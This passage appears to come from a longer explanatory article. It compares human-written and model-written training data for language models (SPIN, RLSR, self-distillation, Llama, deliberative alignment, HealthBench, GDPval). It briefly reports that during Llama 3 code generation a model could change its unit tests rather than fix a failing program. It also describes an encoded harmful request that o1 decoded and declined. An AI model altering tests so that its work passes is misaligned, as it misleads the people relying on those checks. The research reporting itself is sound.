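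The experiment tested only the favourable case. It used a 7-billion-parameter model, and the "human" references came from dialogues that OpenAI models had written. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further SFT on the same kind of data added less than one point. Each round helped less than the last, as the theory predicts for a model approaching its target.

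In one example, the model was asked how people in Southampton commute. Before SPIN, it gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, cycling and walking, which it had probably invented. The reference answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and described the options in general terms. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer did the same. A model can learn a good habit like this from a reference as long as the reference is better than what the model would write.

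*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) keeps the reference but rewards similarity to it instead of exact imitation. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate model turns each answer and the reference into vectors that represent their meaning. The reward for an answer is the cosine similarity between its vector and the reference's, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the meanings diverge. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the most similar answers.

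On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 26.34% of comparisons after RLSR, 21.01% after SFT on the same references, and 30.73% after both in sequence. When the smaller of two similarity models supplied the reward, RLSR beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 other benchmarks, depending on the model and dataset.

Much of RLSR's advantage on those benchmarks came from avoiding the losses that SFT caused. On one dataset, SFT lowered the Qwen model's score in school maths from 81.5% to 73.5%, while RLSR raised it slightly to 83.2%. In competition maths, SFT lowered the score from 25.0% to 20.0%, while RLSR left it at 24.3%. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher for SFT than for RLSR, so the SFT models may simply have changed more from the original model. Ruling this out would require a comparison with SFT at a lower learning rate.

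A similarity reward lets the model use different wording from the reference, but like any reference-based metric, it can't reward an improvement in meaning. It may also barely change when the model makes a small correction, because sentences that differ in one word usually have very similar representations.

The resulting limit differs slightly from SPIN's. When references vary, a model earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most similar to all of them. For *Il pleut*, the model would always answer "It is raining", and so would be right more often than the average translator. A vote among annotators has the same benefit, and also fails when most of them share a mistake.

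### When the model is its own teacher

SFT on references often makes a model worse at things it could already do. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less of this forgetting, even when both methods reach similar results on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the original, measured by the divergence between their outputs on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, whereas references can pull the model much further away.

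Self-distillation tries to get the same protection without a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The teacher sees the prompt and a reference $c$, with an instruction to write an answer of its own. The student sees only the prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. In its basic form, the method minimizes

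$$D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

The student thus learns what it would have written had it seen the reference, instead of learning to reproduce the reference. It also practises continuing its own text, including its errors, and gets guidance on how to recover from them, whereas in SFT the model practises continuing text that someone else wrote.

A test on choosing software tools shows why the teacher can be useful. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct chose correctly 42% of the time on its own and every time as the teacher, when it was given a reference. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, so it wasn't just copying. The teacher's outputs also stayed closer to the original model than those of a model trained by SFT did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

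Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in sequence: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With SFT, the model lost much of each skill once it began the next, but self-distillation let it learn the new skills while keeping the earlier ones.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) helps separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the student's own practice. It trains one model on its own attempts at programming problems, guided by a self-teacher, and another by SFT on the teacher's successful answers. The SFT model learned less about programming and forgot more of its other abilities, even though its training answers were correct and came from a version of the same model. Training on familiar, correct answers therefore does not by itself prevent forgetting. Self-distillation also balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, the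 method used to train R1-Zero.

These benefits don't carry over reliably to models that reason at length before answering. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with a teacher that could see full solutions to maths problems. All five became less accurate on competition maths. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and OLMo-7B-Think, the least affected, fell from 61.2% to 60.4%.

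Access to the solution seems to cause the decline. Qwen3-1.7B improved to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher that was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher was also given a solution. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher model that has seen the solution has no reason to express uncertainty. They measured how often the teacher's most likely next token had a probability below 25%. Seeing the solution reduced the typical share of such positions from 8.3% to 3.5%. Where the student wrote words like "wait" to reconsider a step, the teacher discouraged them if it had seen the solution and encouraged them if it had not. After training, the students checked their work less and backtracked less often. Their accuracy stayed the same or improved when they were limited to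 short answers, but fell when they were allowed to reason for longer.

Even a perfect reference can do harm, because a finished solution leaves out the doubts and false starts that led to it. A model that learns from a teacher that has seen the solution may stop checking for its own mistakes. Turning off extended reasoning during training avoided this damage in Qwen3-4B, whose average score stayed at 59% when extended reasoning was turned back on for the test.

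## What developers of deployed models report

Companies that build widely used models once relied on people to write the answers used for training. Their reports describe a shift to answers that models write and that people or other models select. These reports cover larger models than most academic experiments use, but they are weaker evidence. A company profits from good results, chooses which ones to publish, and rarely releases its training data. It also seldom trains two versions of a model that differ only in whether people or models wrote the answers. The reports are therefore better evidence of what developers do than of how much each change helped.

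### WebGPT and its demonstrators

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model typed commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then wrote a paragraph with its sources. People used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations, mostly answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Labelers also made about 21,500 comparisons between model answers.

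After SFT on the demonstrations, the best model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. Labelers preferred that answer to a demonstrator's 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. Nakano and colleagues conclude that the comparisons were essential, because a model that only imitates its demonstrators shouldn't win more than half the time. They allow that such a model still might, by making fewer random mistakes.

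The selected answer also beat a single answer from the same SFT model 68% of the time. If win rates combine as the reward model assumes, the SFT model alone would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time. On that estimate, selection moved the model from well behind the people it imitated to slightly ahead of them.

In the comparison, the model had 64 attempts and the demonstrator had one. This was unfair as a contest between writers, but the unfairness matters less to a developer who wants the best answer for a training set. A bigger concern is that labelers judged the final answers by the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training data, so the model had learned what these labelers liked. Their preference also did not guarantee accuracy. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, which was below the human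 score.

WebGPT also beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put less weight on this figure because many of those questions had only a few low-effort replies.

### Llama 2 and the case for comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta set aside millions of outside SFT examples and got better results from a much smaller set that its vendors' annotators wrote with care. Meta stopped collecting these examples at 27,540. It then examined 180 examples by hand and was surprised to find that the SFT model's outputs were "often competitive" with the handwritten answers. It shifted its effort to comparisons between model outputs and collected about 1.4 million of them.

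The check on 180 examples is weak evidence. The paper doesn't report a win rate or whether the reviewers knew which answers were human. "Competitive" means about as good, which is how a model that imitates its references well should perform. The result was a sensible reason to stop buying more of the same references, but it didn't show that they were worse than the model's outputs.

The paper argues more broadly that even skilled annotators write unevenly, so SFT teaches the model their worst answers along with their best. It also says that the writing ability of the most skilled annotators caps the model's performance. People are more consistent when they compare two answers, so a reward model quickly learns to give the bad ones low scores. They can also recognise a good answer from the model that no annotator may have thought of. The paper compares this to art, which people can appreciate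 and criticise without being accomplished artists.

The point about uneven writing follows directly from the SFT loss. The cap holds less strictly, because a model that averages out its annotators' separate mistakes can sometimes outperform all of them. The paper also cites two studies as evidence that models had surpassed human annotators in certain tasks, but one of them, by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, tested ChatGPT on labelling text rather than writing it.

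The comparison with art criticism holds only where people can see which answer is better. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. In Meta's data, the reward model for helpfulness predicted annotators' choices 81% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure. Comparisons are therefore most useful while a model still writes some clearly bad answers, before its answers all become similar in quality.

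### Selected answers in Llama 3

By the next generation, most of the SFT data consisted of the model's own answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's latest model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best one for training. Meta then trained the model with DPO, adding a small SFT term like the one in CPO. Meta ran this cycle six times, collecting new comparisons each round.

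After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could still edit it or tell the model how to revise it. This let them add something that neither answer contained without writing a whole reference. The reward model then learned to rank the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

Meta used models to write more than 2.7 million coding examples for Llama 3. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" says that intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the model's coding problems, but that generated data was cheaper, easier to scale, and not limited by the annotators' expertise. The smaller Llama 3 models improved a lot when trained on a larger model's code. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, did not improve when trained on its own code and sometimes got worse. This fits the theory that a model has little to learn from its own outputs unless something selects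 or corrects them.

Meta addressed this by running the programs. The model wrote a program and a set of unit tests, and if the program failed, the model received the error message and tried again. This process produced about a million coding dialogues. The paper reports that about 20% of the programs were wrong at first but that the model corrected them. However, the model could respond to a failure by changing the test instead. A wrong program would pass a matching wrong test, so this check was weaker than one with tests from an independent source.

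For other data, Meta scored examples with both the reward model and a prompted version of Llama 3, which often disagreed, and kept any example that either one rated highly. This rule kept more of the good examples than either model would have alone, but it also kept bad examples that only one of them had rated highly.

### Safety answers written from rules

Refusing a dangerous request is the kind of behaviour for which human demonstrations seemed hardest to replace, because no verifier can check it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train it without any human-written answers. People write the safety rules, and the model writes the examples:

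1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it a request together with the relevant rules, and have it reason about how they apply before answering.
3. Filter the results with a reward model that can also see the rules.
4. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers that remain.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

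The fine-tuning prompts omit the rules, so the model has to learn to recall them. The approach resembles self-distillation, except that the teacher's prompt contains instructions instead of a reference.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, works out that the rules forbid helping someone evade the police, and declines.

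Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, also used written principles, but only to produce training labels, and the model trained on those labels never trained on the principles themselves. OpenAI argues that a model that must infer the rules from labelled examples needs more data and draws the boundaries less accurately.

OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get harmful answers and at answering harmless requests that looked risky. This comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, reasons at length before it answers. That reasoning could help it detect coded requests regardless of who wrote its training data. A fairer test would compare o1 with the same reasoning model trained on human-written refusals.

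### What people still write

In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that model-written data has "largely won" for SFT. He dates the change to GPT-4, because earlier models weren't reliable enough to write or judge training data. He describes a more mixed picture for preference data. Academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, and he estimates that they cost less than a cent each, compared with $1 to $10 or more for a human label. Yet leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some later studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model.

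It is hard to tell from what companies publish how much supervised fine-tuning data humans still write. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists "small amounts of human-curated data" among its fine-tuning sources. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) covers scores, prices and safeguards but does not identify who or what wrote the model's training answers.

Lambert describes a recent method that uses a short hint about a mistake instead of a complete correct solution. For Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, a judge checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and, where it found one, inserted a hint. The model then learned to write what it would have written with the hint in view.

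Lambert thinks people help set the frontier and get new abilities started, and model-written data then scales those abilities up. For instance, Meta used 1,000 SFT examples about dates to teach Llama 2 to take account of when a user was asking. DeepSeek also kept some human annotation for tasks without a reliable verifier.

The best-documented writing by experts is for tests of models. Companies pay professionals to write realistic tasks, grading criteria, and their own answers for comparison. Two of OpenAI's tests, one in medicine and one in office work, therefore compare models with people who have more expertise than the usual annotator.

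### Physicians and HealthBench

For HealthBench, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped OpenAI create 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 did the grading and agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

Physicians also wrote answers, some from scratch and some by trying to improve a model's draft. Those who wrote unaided scored lowest. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) likewise reports that physicians scored below the most advanced models but could improve answers from older ones. They raised the score when working from drafts by OpenAI's September 2024 models, but not when working from drafts by GPT-4.1 and o3 in April 2025.

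One explanation is that the newer drafts were already as good as a physician could make them. Another is that the criteria didn't reward the physicians' changes. If a draft covers eight of ten criteria in 400 words and a physician cuts it to the three points a frightened patient needs to act on, the patient may be better off, but the score falls. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot, so the format may favour the models. GPT-4.1 was also grading its own answers.

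The result still matters for training data, because a developer has no reason to pay for a physician's edits if they no longer improve the score it trains for. Editing a draft is cheaper than writing a reference, and it was one of the writing jobs that Meta had kept for people.

A harder test, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. Physicians had unlimited time and web access, and their answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, a version with clinical tools scored 59.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. About a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, which probably worked against the models. But OpenAI built the test and ran it on its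 own products, and the choice of criteria could explain why GPT-5.4 scored above the physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored level with them.

### Professionals and GDPval

*GDPval* also relies on people for grading. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. Each contributed tasks based on real work and produced the finished item, such as a spreadsheet, legal document or slide presentation. Tasks took seven hours on average. At least three reviewers checked each of the 1,320 tasks.

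OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for its published results. Other professionals in the same occupation read each request and ranked the unlabelled deliverables. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

The main score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied. The news site CoinGeek gives GPT-5's first score, and the others come from OpenAI's publications:

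| Model | Published | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Ties count in the model's favour, so a score of 50% would not mean equality. A model that was as good as the professionals and tied with them a fifth of the time would score 60%. In 2025, the professionals were still ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, winning 52.4% of comparisons outright. The paper's claim that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks" doesn't fit the 47.6% beside it.

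By April 2026, the professionals won only 15.1% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. The model won more often than they did unless about 70% of the comparisons were ties, which is unlikely for such varied work. Noise among graders can't explain so large a margin, even though any two graders agreed only 71% of the time. This conclusion assumes that experts graded the 2026 comparisons, as they did in 2025.

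Those graders took more than an hour per comparison, and a model could save that time. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, but recommended it only as a supplement. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge throughout its main analysis of GDPval tasks. Gemini and two other models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. The judges were therefore fairly consistent, but they could share a preference for how models write.

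Human graders may have had such preferences too, since the blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Presentation also affected the results. Claude did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files for formatting faults raised its win rate by five percentage points.

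OpenAI's choice of what to publish makes it harder to compare companies. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*, from the German technology site heise online, points out that several benchmarks in the GPT-5.5 announcement have no scores for rival models. The GDPval results do include rival models, which also passed 80% or scored well above the 2025 results, so the improvement isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

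GDPval gives the model all the information it needs in one request, whereas professionals often have to work out what a client wants, so it is limited as a measure of whether models can replace workers. This limitation matters less for judging references, because annotators also write from self-contained prompts. The professionals in GDPval spent far longer on each deliverable than annotators usually spend on an answer. If the professionals' work now loses most comparisons, the references in a typical SFT set would probably do worse on the same tasks.

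### What developers lose without human references

When a model writes training data, the model trained on that data picks up its habits. In early rounds of Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data. It wrote rules to remove some examples and limited how many could contain phrases like "I'm sorry". Such rules work on habits that someone has noticed, but a tendency to agree with the user or to leave out the same kind of caveat has no fixed wording to search for.

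For Llama 2, only the 70-billion-parameter model wrote answers for the reward model to choose from, and Meta trained all the smaller chat models on the selected ones. Any mistake the reward model missed could spread to every model in the family. Human annotators' mistakes vary more, so training can partly average them out. Lambert reports a similar rule of thumb for preference data, that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased.

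Training on model outputs can also weaken some abilities. Meta trained one version of Llama 2 only on answers from the version before it, and the new version became worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best answers from earlier versions, though it published no figures. Lambert considers model collapse an outdated worry for developers who take such precautions, which include mixing in human data, using several different models as teachers, and filtering strictly. The rhyming problem partly supports him, because a wider mix of data solved it, but Meta had to notice the problem first.

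People also have less direct say in what the model learns when they compare two answers instead of writing a demonstration, because they can only choose between what the model has offered rather than decide every word. In Meta's safety data for Llama 2, both answers were unsafe in 35% of comparisons. The annotator could mark one as less bad, but had no safe answer to choose. A written reference would have supplied one, as would the editing step that Meta later used for Llama 3.

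Developers reply that they still rely on human judgment, but at different points in the process. People write the safety rules, compare the answers and draw up the grading criteria. OpenAI argues that rules let it specify in finer detail than before when a model should help, refuse or give a safe partial answer. Rules are also easier to correct, because a company can change a rule in one place but would have to find and rewrite every demonstration that reflected the old policy. Outsiders can also read and dispute a rule if the company publishes it.

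The reply is weaker for cases the rules don't foresee. A nurse answering a worried parent may mention a warning sign missing from the criteria, and the model can learn it from her. If she writes only the criteria, a model determines how they apply to each request. In deliberative alignment, one model uses the rules to write the answer and another uses them to filter the result. If both misapply a rule in the same way, the error enters the training data without anyone having seen it. Having people read a random sample of the accepted answers would catch some of these errors and take far less work than writing every answer by hand.
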